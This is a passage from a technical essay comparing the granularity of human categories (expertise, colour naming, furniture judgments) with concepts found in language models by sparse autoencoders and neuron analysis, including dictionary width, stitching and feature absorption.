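One of the 1976 participants, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes for airplanes than the other students did and described different movements for different types of plane. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied this effect in 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices on the other group's animals, so the comparison did not depend on general differences between experts and other people.

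Tanaka and Taylor asked dog experts and birdwatchers to list attributes of dogs and birds at different category levels. For animals outside their field, participants listed many new attributes at the basic level ("dog" or "bird") and far fewer for particular breeds or species. Within their field, they listed almost as many new attributes for breeds or species as at the basic level. When asked to name pictures as quickly as possible, birdwatchers used names such as "robin" for 74% of the bird pictures, and dog experts named the breed for 40% of the dog pictures. Outside their field, the two groups together used the specific name only 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor attribute the difference between the two kinds of expert to how they use their knowledge. Birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds.

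In the third task, participants saw a category name and then a picture, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. The average times for correct matches, in milliseconds, were:

| Participants and pictures | Species or breed | "Bird" or "dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
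| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

The advantage of the basic level, about 90 milliseconds outside their field, had all but disappeared within it.

Whether expertise moves the basic level depends on how one defines it. Tanaka and Taylor think it does not, because "dog" is still the broadest category whose members have similar shapes, even for experts. In their view, expertise makes the level below easier to reach. *The Expertise of Perception* (Tanaka and Philibert, 2022) describes a downward shift in the level at which experts recognise objects. Someone comparing a model with people should therefore say whether they define the basic level by shared attributes and shapes or by the name that people prefer.

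The preferred level can also change without expertise. *Familiarity effects on categorization levels of faces and objects* (2009) found that detailed knowledge of an individual can make people identify it as that individual first, and that they are then slower to place it in a general category. The preferred level also varies between communities. Tanaka and Taylor cite fieldwork among the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who identify plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree", and whose children learn the more specific names first.

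### Languages that divide the same colours differently

Colour allows precise comparisons between languages because researchers can show everyone the same samples. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* describes the main source, the World Color Survey, which covered 110 unwritten languages with about 24 speakers of each. Each speaker named 330 coloured chips, one at a time.

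The languages differ in how many categories they use. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay, who began the survey, had proposed that colour vocabularies grow in a fixed order. A language first separates dark from light, then adds red, then green and yellow, then blue and others. Each new term divides an existing category, so a language late in the sequence subdivides the categories of an earlier one. On this view, two languages can agree on borders and still differ in granularity.

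Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain the variation as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener infers the colour from the word. Because similar colours are hard to tell apart, what the speaker has in mind, M, is a small cloud of colours around a chip and not a single point. W is the word and U the actual colour. An efficient language minimises

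$$F_\beta = I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;U)$$

I(M;W) is complexity, the number of bits the word carries about what the speaker has in mind. If all chips come up equally often and each has only one name, complexity equals the granularity score that Shani and colleagues use. I(W;U) is accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour. This approach is called the information bottleneck because everything the listener learns has to pass through the word.

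β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity. With a single word for every colour, complexity and accuracy are both 0, so F is 0. Splitting the colours into two equal halves adds 1 bit of complexity. At β = 1.03, this improves F only if accuracy rises by more than 1/1.03, or about 0.97 bits. The rise is always less than 1 bit because colours near the border are easy to confuse, so only a split between well-separated groups improves F. As β increases, less clear-cut splits also improve F, and the best system has more categories.

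Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted β to English and to each language in the survey. The values averaged about 1.03, and small differences among them accounted for much of the variation in the number of categories. To check that the test wasn't too easy to pass, they made 39 altered versions of each language's colour system by shifting all its categories around the colour circle. The real system was more efficient than every altered version in 93% of the languages.

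The model also predicts that a new category begins weakly, in a region where speakers don't agree on a name. In Culina, an Amazonian language, some speakers use a word for green, but it isn't the most common name for any chip. A map that shows only the most common name for each chip would omit this category. Agarabi and Dyimini both have six main categories, but speakers of Dyimini agree much more on which chips are blue.

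The model predicts that yellow appears before black, white and red, but the languages with the fewest categories have those three and lack a dominant yellow. The model also needs an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from the naming data and used for every culture. They guarded against overfitting by testing it on languages left out of the estimate, but the fit still depended on the estimate. On a scale from 0 (identical naming) to 1 (unrelated naming), the average gap between prediction and data was 0.18 with their estimate and 0.39 when they assumed that people mention all colours equally often.

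Knowing that languages are efficient also doesn't explain how they became so. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether the pressure towards efficiency comes from children learning a language or from adults using it. Efficiency doesn't require human biology either. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), pairs of networks trained to play a colour-discrimination game developed vocabularies with a balance of complexity and accuracy very similar to that of human languages, as long as they had to communicate in discrete symbols. Two systems can have the same balance but different category boundaries, so showing that a model's categories are efficient doesn't show that they match human ones.

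The theory can rule out some ways of dividing colours as wasteful, but there is an efficient system for every value of β, so it doesn't single out one correct number of categories to compare against. Something similar may hold beyond colour. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) lists evidence for efficient naming of relatives, containers, seasons and numbers.

### Disagreement within a language

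Speakers of one language don't share a single set of categories either. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, speakers of Hadzane, the language of a small group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, were asked to name 23 coloured tiles. The average speaker named only about half of them, and the average tile received eight different names, about as many as it did from Somali speakers. When one Hadzane speaker gave several tiles the same name, the tiles fell within a single colour category common across the world's languages 74% of the time. Most of these common categories were therefore present in the community, but no individual had them all.

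People may use different names for the same category. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) had one person name 30 colour samples and a partner guess which sample each name referred to. They compared the samples directly with the guesses, so they could see which colours people treated as alike without analysing the names.

People also disagree about objects. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about such items between sessions. These changes suggest that membership is a matter of degree and that the categories have no exact border. If each student had a sharp but slightly different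 definition of furniture, their own answers would have stayed the same.

Hampton reanalysed these answers in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose with the item's rated typicality. Some items departed from this pattern, partly because unfamiliar things seem less typical and partly because people associate some items with a category for reasons other than membership. Typicality ratings and yes-or-no answers are therefore related but not interchangeable. Shani and colleagues took about 43% of their test items from the 1978 study, so they compare models with people on some items that people themselves could not place in a category.

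### Why dictionary senses can be too fine

Researchers often use dictionaries as a ready-made set of human categories. WordNet, a large database of English, lists the senses of each word and arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. It has separate senses for a bank as a company and a bank as a building. Both fit the sentence "she walked to the bank", so two annotators who understand it in the same way may choose different senses. Lexicographers try to record every distinction that some use of a word might require, but the single sentence an annotator sees often doesn't specify which sense is meant.

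A model that merged the two senses of "bank" would be coarser than WordNet, but perhaps no coarser than an ordinary reader. One remedy is to merge the senses that annotators confuse and score the model against both the original and merged lists. If the model scores poorly only on the original list, the mismatch may come from distinctions that readers don't make.

The depth of a word in WordNet's hierarchy is also a poor guide to its level. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) tried to use depth to order answers such as "San Diego", "California" and "the United States" from fine to coarse. WordNet could place only 18% of the answers. The WordNet method put 67% of the pairs within such lists in the right order, compared with 52% for counting words and 89% for a measure trained on the task. The correct orders were generated by a language model, so these figures show agreement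 with that model's orderings and not directly with people's. The same answer could also stand at different levels in different lists, since "England" is a precise answer to some questions and a vague one to others.

### Stating the reference and measuring human agreement

A claim that a model's concepts are "finer than humans'" should name the population, the language and the level of categorization. A model that separates sparrows from finches makes finer distinctions than the students in Rosch's studies, but may match birdwatchers. Language models learn from text by both groups, so neither is the obvious standard. The better choice depends on the model's use, and is probably birdwatchers for monitoring wildlife and students for a children's picture book.

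Using several reference sets also helps. For animals, these could be the names that most people use, the species that birdwatchers distinguish, and the groups recognised by speakers of a language such as Tzeltal. If a model's concepts subdivide the first set and match the second, the model has a granularity that some people use. If its concepts cross category boundaries in every set, the mismatch is harder to attribute to the choice of reference.

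Before measuring how often a model agrees with people, researchers should measure how often people agree with one another. Suppose that 60% of people say bookends are furniture and 40% say they aren't. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the majority answer would agree with a random person 60% of the time, which is low but still higher than the rate between two people. On chairs, which everyone calls furniture, 60% would be a serious failure. An average over both kinds of item would hide this difference, so it is better to report clear and borderline cases separately.

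The comparison should also measure the model and the people in the same way. A group's average answer is less noisy than any one person's, so a model can agree with the average more closely than individuals agree with each other. Wieling and colleagues' study of foreign accents avoided this problem by comparing each listener with the rest of the group. Asking the same people twice, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, provides another check, because we shouldn't expect a model to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do.

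## Choosing the dictionary size

A researcher comparing a model's concepts with human categories has to choose both the human categories and the number of latents in the dictionary. Changing the number of latents can split or merge categories even though the model stays the same.

Early work on sparse autoencoders showed that a larger dictionary can divide concepts more finely. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place: one for letters in such strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encoded plain text. In 2024, Templeton reported that a larger dictionary for another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent.

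The base64 latents subdivide a category that the smaller dictionary already had, just as cutting a dialect tree at a lower height splits its groups. The chemical elements, however, were missing from the smaller dictionary. If additional latents mostly subdivide existing categories, a small dictionary gives a coarse but complete picture of the model. But if they mostly add missing categories, the lack of a penguin latent in a small dictionary is poor evidence that the model has no concept of penguins. Leask and colleagues describe both findings and set out to measure how much of each occurs.

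### Eight dictionaries for the same model

They trained eight dictionaries on activations from one point in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. All eight had the same training text and the same sparsity penalty, and each was twice as wide as the one before:

| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
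| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary's width lowers the error, by 18% the first time and by 6% the last. Because the gains shrink gradually, these results don't show a width at which the dictionary is complete and more latents would be useless.

L0 barely changes after the third row. An average input activates about 43 latents whether the dictionary has 3,000 or nearly 100,000, so the average latent must be active less often as the dictionary grows. It is active on about one input in 22 in the smallest dictionary and one in 2,200 in the largest. The latents of a larger dictionary are therefore narrower on average, whatever the model's own concepts are like.

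### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

To find out what the additional latents do, Leask and colleagues moved them between dictionaries, a technique they call stitching. They first compared each latent in the dictionary of 1,536 with those in the dictionary of 768 to find the most similar one. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two latents have the same direction and 0 if their directions are at right angles. A latent for the word "with" had a near copy (0.99). A latent for "make sure" had no counterpart, and its closest match (0.35) was active on words such as "suggest" and "note".

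Error was higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active than on other inputs, by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary but only 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary evidently had no other way to represent the phrase.

The next step was to insert the larger dictionary's latents into the smaller one, one at a time, and see whether the error fell. Bussmann and Leask give the results in an earlier account of the work:

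| Highest similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

A latent that supplies missing information lowers the error, while one that repeats information raises it because the dictionary then adds the same thing twice. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% gap between the two dictionaries.

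The reconstruction latents work better as replacements. Leask and colleagues linked latents from the two dictionaries whenever their similarity exceeded 0.7. This produced small families, such as one latent in the smaller dictionary linked to two in the larger. When the researchers replaced a family's latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger, L0 (the number of active latents) almost always fell, while the replacements carried much the same information.

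Some latents in a wider dictionary subdivide latents from a narrower one, while others have no counterpart there. Widening a dictionary therefore differs from cutting a dialect tree at a lower level, which only subdivides existing groups.

The number of latents counted as novel depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the latents above it lowered the error anyway. In two dictionaries for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found that latents went from lowering the error to raising it at about 0.4. The count also depends on the smaller dictionary used for comparison, since a latent that is new compared with 768 others may be a copy of one among 3,072.

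Bussmann and Leask also combined latents from dictionaries of different sizes into one dictionary. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest dictionary, then went through the larger ones in order, adding only latents whose similarity to everything already included was below 0.7. Of the 97,536 latents in the seven dictionaries up to a width of 49,152, about 40,000 passed this test. After some retraining, the combined dictionary had a lower error than the one with 98,304 latents, but it also used more active latents per input (a higher L0). A version with about 10,500 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and ordinary dictionaries with a higher L0 also have lower errors.

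### Latents that combine independent properties

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. This can happen when a latent combines properties, like the "blue square" latent in the nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes. Splitting can't explain it, because a subdivision should have one parent. Combining more properties saves more active latents but requires a wider dictionary. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, representing the properties separately takes 30 latents, with three active for each object, while representing every combination takes 1,000, with one active.

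If the directions for "blue" and "square" are equally long and at right angles, their sum has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, to each of them. This similarity is just above the threshold, so a "blue square" latent would count as a reconstruction latent with two parents. The sum of three such directions has a similarity of only 1/√3, or 0.58, to each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. But inserting it should raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did that, so such combinations were probably rare among them, at least in this pair of fairly small dictionaries.

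One can look for combinations by subtracting the latents' directions. If each of the nine latents is the sum of a colour and a shape, subtracting "blue square" from "red square" gives the same result as subtracting "blue circle" from "red circle". This pattern would be unlikely if the model had learned nine unrelated categories.

Leask and colleagues automated the search for parts with a meta-dictionary. Instead of activations, it describes the latents themselves as sums of more general directions, which the researchers call meta-latents. They trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary, using about four meta-latents for each latent. These are some of the results:

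| Latent | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The parts resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the meta-dictionary. To check that the descriptions of the parts were meaningful, the researchers gave another language model those for a single latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

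This shows that many latents share parts, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no separate concept of Einstein. The meta-dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation among the latents' directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Most people would also describe a penguin by its parts, as a bird that swims and lives in the far south, and they still have a separate concept of penguins.

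The meta-latents that make up the Einstein latent also cut across human categories. People wouldn't classify scientists by the first letter of their names, but that letter is useful for predicting text. If the meta-latents are closer to the model's own features than the Einstein latent is, then a narrower dictionary is closer to the model but not necessarily to human categories.

### Splits without a finer concept

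When a latent for robins splits into several, the model doesn't necessarily distinguish several kinds of robin. For example, suppose a model's activations come only from robins and hammers, and lie in a plane, each with length 1. The robin activations are spread evenly over 20 degrees to either side of one direction, and the hammer activations are spread the same way around a perpendicular direction. The dictionary may use only the strongest latent on each input, so L0 is 1. If the angle between an activation and its latent is θ, the squared error is sin²θ.

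The best dictionary with two latents has one in the middle of each source. With a for 20 degrees in radians (0.349), its average error is

$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\sin^2\theta\,d\theta=\frac12-\frac{\sin 2a}{4a}\approx 0.040$$

If the dictionary instead has 1,000 latents pointing in random directions around the circle, the nearest latent to an activation is on average less than a fifth of a degree away. The average error is about 0.00002, which is 2,000 times smaller than before. L0 is the same, so the random dictionary has the better score. About 110 of its latents fall among the robins, and each is active on a small fraction of them. Someone reading the texts for one latent might well find something they have in common, even though the source has no subgroups.

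In a plane, any direction is close to at least one of 1,000 random directions. Real activations vary in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which 1,000 random directions would cover much less closely. But training still favors splitting, because whenever activations vary within a group, a second latent for that group can lower the reconstruction error without raising L0. Training doesn't test whether there is a border between the activations the two latents represent.

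Labels that make sense are weak evidence too. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which researchers fixed or nearly fixed part of a dictionary at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a test where a language model uses a latent's description to predict when the latent will be active, these dictionaries scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of detecting a concept with a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Training does matter in some tests. For example, a dictionary with random decoder directions was markedly worse at changing a model's behaviour on a grammatical task through a few latents.

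The best evidence that wider dictionaries can find real distinctions comes from models of board games, because researchers know the state of the board and can check the latents against it. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with 8,192 latents represented known properties of the board better than dictionaries with 4,096, even though the two sizes scored about the same on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error. Researchers have no comparable way to check the latents for a language model's concept of birds.

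### Dictionaries with too few latents

A dictionary that is too narrow causes the opposite error. For example, a model might have separate features for "bird" and "nest", at right angles to each other, and half of the texts about birds might also mention a nest, while no other texts do. A dictionary with only one latent for both features could use it for "bird". It would then reconstruct the texts about birds alone perfectly and omit the nest from the others, with an average squared error of 0.5 across the texts about birds.

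It can do better by tilting the latent towards "nest". With no constant offset, the best direction is 0.85 parts bird to 0.53 parts nest:

| Text | True values (bird, nest) | Rebuilt values (bird, nest) |
|---|---|---|
| a bird, no nest | 1, 0 | 0.72, 0.45 |
| a bird and a nest | 1, 1 | 1.17, 0.72 |

The average error falls to 0.19, but the dictionary now adds almost half of the nest feature when it reconstructs a text about a bird without a nest. A dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. The amount of mixing depends on how often the features occur together. If nests never appeared in texts about birds, the best single latent would contain none of the nest feature. The mixed latent is most active on texts with both a bird and a nest, so a researcher who reads only the strongest examples might name it "nesting birds" and conclude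 that the model has a narrower category than it does.

When a wider dictionary replaces one latent with two, the cause may be hedging in the narrow dictionary or splitting in the wide one. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post proposed checking how often the new latents are active together, which helps distinguish these cases. One character cannot be both a letter and a digit, so latents for letters and digits subdivide the base64 category. "Bird" and "nest" are often present together, so latents for them separate two properties instead of dividing one category.

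The commenter also suggested tracking a known set of categories across several dictionary sizes. A small dictionary might have one latent for all the days of the week. A larger one should eventually have seven, and if the days are real units in the model, still larger ones should stay at seven. In the robin example, the splitting never stops. A latent count that stays the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes is therefore better evidence of real units than any single split. Similarly, a wide gap between mergers in a dialect tree is a reason to cut the tree there.

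A single dictionary size can be too large for some subjects and too small for others. Shi and colleagues report that on artificial data with known features, dictionaries recover frequent features better than rare ones. One commenter similarly argued that dictionaries trained on real data, whatever their size, split some features too finely and miss others that are too rare. A dictionary might thus have several latents for dogs and none for shoebills. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model divides mammals more finely than birds, when the difference reflects how often the training text mentions each animal.

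Widening the dictionary might never capture everything. Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which gives the share of the variation in activations that a dictionary with M latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186+2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, the share is 31% at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes the researchers tested. It may include non-sparse features, which this kind of dictionary isn't suited to represent at any size.

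### How far repeated runs agree

Drawing another 1,000 random directions for the robins and hammers would give almost the same error but put the borders between latents in different places. Training a real dictionary also starts from random values, determined by a number called the seed. If two runs with different seeds give different latents, the differences can't be facts about the model.

When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Chance can't explain this, because random directions in 768 dimensions almost never come that close. But a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so a counterpart may be active on a noticeably different set of texts. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, the remaining 6% would be about 2,900, enough to include many apparent categories that another dictionary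 of the same size would lack.

Random variation also affects the scores researchers use to compare dictionary widths. One of these, targeted probe perturbation, starts with classifiers that detect different topics in a model's activations. The researcher removes the latents most associated with one topic and checks whether only that topic's classifier gets worse. Leask and colleagues found that wider GPT-2 dictionaries generally did worse on this measure, though not at every increase in width. However, an audit reviewed by Shi and colleagues found that when 50 latents are removed, repeating the measurement on the same dictionary changes the score by about 23%. The audit treats a difference between two single measurements as reliable only if it is at least about 3.93 times that variation, so two scores would have to differ by about 90% of their value. Scores based on detecting a concept varied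 by only 0.2%.

Leask and colleagues also tried detecting concepts with a single latent. The best dictionary size varied across eight sets of texts, which included product reviews and texts in several languages. The best size also seems to depend on the goal. SAEBench, a benchmark with more than 200 dictionaries, found that going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and the match between latents and their descriptions in every design tested. But in all designs except one, it also worsened absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers.

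Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. In comparisons with human categories, this risks selecting evidence to fit the conclusion, as Kurath did with isoglosses. A researcher could try eight widths and report only the one that best matches the human categories. It is safer to decide in advance how to choose the width, using data other than the categories under test, or to report the result at every width.

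A further safeguard, modeled on the dialectologists' bootstrapping, is to train several dictionaries at each width, with different seeds and text samples, and count how often a given distinction appears. If robins and penguins activate different latents in nearly all of them, the distinction doesn't depend on one run or one width. It could still come from the method, because the same kind of sparsity penalty can push every dictionary to split a group or combine properties.

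### Reading neurons instead

Interpreting neurons directly avoids having to choose a dictionary size, but until recently it seemed impractical. Cammarata recalls that in 2023, a rater gave the median neuron of a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an automated project at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of the neurons it examined by its most generous measure.

In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, with their positive and negative values counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. One neuron is strongly active on the *Titanic* and weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Its category is a single ship if the threshold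 is high and something like early ocean travel if it is low. Studying neurons removes the need to choose a dictionary size, but the researcher's choice of threshold still affects the granularity.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the string "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. Each step is easy to follow, but the resulting category has no human name, so a neuron can be understandable without matching any human category.

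Tigges and colleagues tested similar claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what activated each neuron and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. They then had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Using only a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling them from closely related text, as a question about robins and penguins would require, is harder.

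Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, scaled by how active it is. The researchers interpreted these directions with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a change in the activations makes more likely. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the subjects of those texts, the neuron mixes computer security with religion, but its output has a single function, which is to promote the word "John". The J-lens is a linear approximation, so it can miss some of a neuron's effects.

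Other researchers disagree about how far this goes. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread and presents a system of several AI agents to explain them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, though only 1.4-fold in one.

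The same study found that the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on whether the expert that is always on is counted. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts but left the always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These results concern how many neurons a model needs, not how many meanings each neuron has. inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate. A model could use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a token even if each had one clear meaning, but a person trying to read its categories would then have to combine far more neurons than the 40 or so latents that describe an activation in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

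Neurons and dictionaries may also describe different things. Leask and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. The neurons in this debate are inside the blocks that compute those additions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models at or near full capacity to crowd features together in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If that is right, dictionaries are still needed even if neurons are clear, because anyone who wants to know what the residual stream contains at a given point has to separate the features there.

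Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To compare categories, however, someone still has to decide which neurons belong together. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. What a model knows about penguins may be spread over neurons for birds, swimming, Antarctica and words that start with P. Whether it groups penguins with robins then depends on which of these neurons one counts and how one weights them.

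## Choosing the sparsity

A dictionary's other main setting is L0, the average number of latents active at once. A lower L0 makes descriptions easier to read, but it can also make a latent miss some members of its category. A latent for birds might be active on robins, sparrows and eagles but not on penguins, even if the model treats penguins as birds. This is called absorption, and it happens when a more specific latent, such as one for penguins, is active in place of the general one.

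Absorption can be especially misleading in comparisons with people, because people also recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognise it as a bird. A researcher who found a "bird" latent that did not activate on penguins might conclude that the model shares this pattern, when the dictionary caused the gap.

### How absorption lowers the penalty

Suppose a model has a feature for birds, with direction **f**₁, and a feature for penguins, with direction **f**₂. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Every penguin is a bird, so the activation is **f**₁ + **f**₂ for a text about penguins and **f**₁ for a text about any other bird.

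Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analyse a set of dictionaries for features related in this way. Each dictionary has a latent for the general feature and one for the specific feature. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the general feature the specific latent has taken over:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | **f**₁ − δ**f**₂ | **f**₁ |
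| Penguin | **f**₂ | **f**₂ + δ**f**₁ |

Taking each latent's value to be the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation gives:

| Text about | Bird latent | Penguin latent | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| another bird | 1 | 0 | **f**₁ |
| a penguin | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)**f**₁ + **f**₂ + δ**f**₁ = **f**₁ + **f**₂ |

On penguins, the bird latent supplies δ less of the bird feature and the penguin latent supplies δ more, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The penalty does depend on δ. Chanin and colleagues use the older penalty, on the sum of the latents' values, which is 2 − δ for penguins and 1 for other birds. If p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with the bird feature alone, the expected penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

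$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

In their toy experiments, the general feature occurs in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. If birds and penguins had these rates, p₁₁ would be 0.05 and p₁₀ would be 0.20:

| δ | Bird latent's value on penguins | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 |

Increasing δ lowers the penalty without worsening reconstruction, so training pushes δ towards 1. At δ = 1, the bird latent doesn't activate on penguins, and the penguin latent supplies both features.

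The result doesn't depend on the details of the penalty. In this derivation, the penguin latent's decoder direction grows from length 1 to √2. Many dictionaries fix that length at 1, so the latent's value must be √2. The penalty at δ = 1 is then about 0.271, still below 0.300. If the penalty counts active latents, a partial takeover doesn't lower it, because both latents remain active on penguins. A complete takeover still cuts the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

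To test whether training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionaries recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, they showed absorption for that pair but still recovered the other two.

Absorption can occur even when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. In one variation, this was true of 5% of the specific feature's appearances, and the general latent had a value of 1.00 when its feature was present alone and 0.67 when both were present. In another, the strength of the general feature varied. When both features were present, the general latent had a value of 0.22 at normal strength and 0 at three-quarters strength. A researcher who counts a latent as active whenever its value is above zero could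 therefore find that a bird latent is active on some texts about penguins but not on others with the same meaning.

### Absorption in real dictionaries

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a category whose members they already know. Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, prompts with solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded its activations at the word whose first letter it had to give. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a single direction in the activations. They then compared the probes with latents from Google's public dictionaries for the model, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

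No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes, so the activations contained information about spelling that the latents didn't capture. With a low L0, the letter latents were rarely active on wrong words but missed many right ones. As L0 increased, they missed fewer words but were active on more wrong ones.

In a dictionary with an L0 of 59, one latent seemed to represent words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent for forms of the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

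Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that most people would label with the word's meaning.

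The same dictionaries also split single letters between latents. One had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and with a lowercase l. Such splits are easier to handle than absorption, because a researcher can find the two latents and combine them. Absorption leaves scattered exceptions that don't appear among a latent's strongest examples, which are what people usually read when they name it.

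To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent or latents that best identified each letter, so that they wouldn't count an ordinary split as absorption. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the spelling than the rest and a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0.

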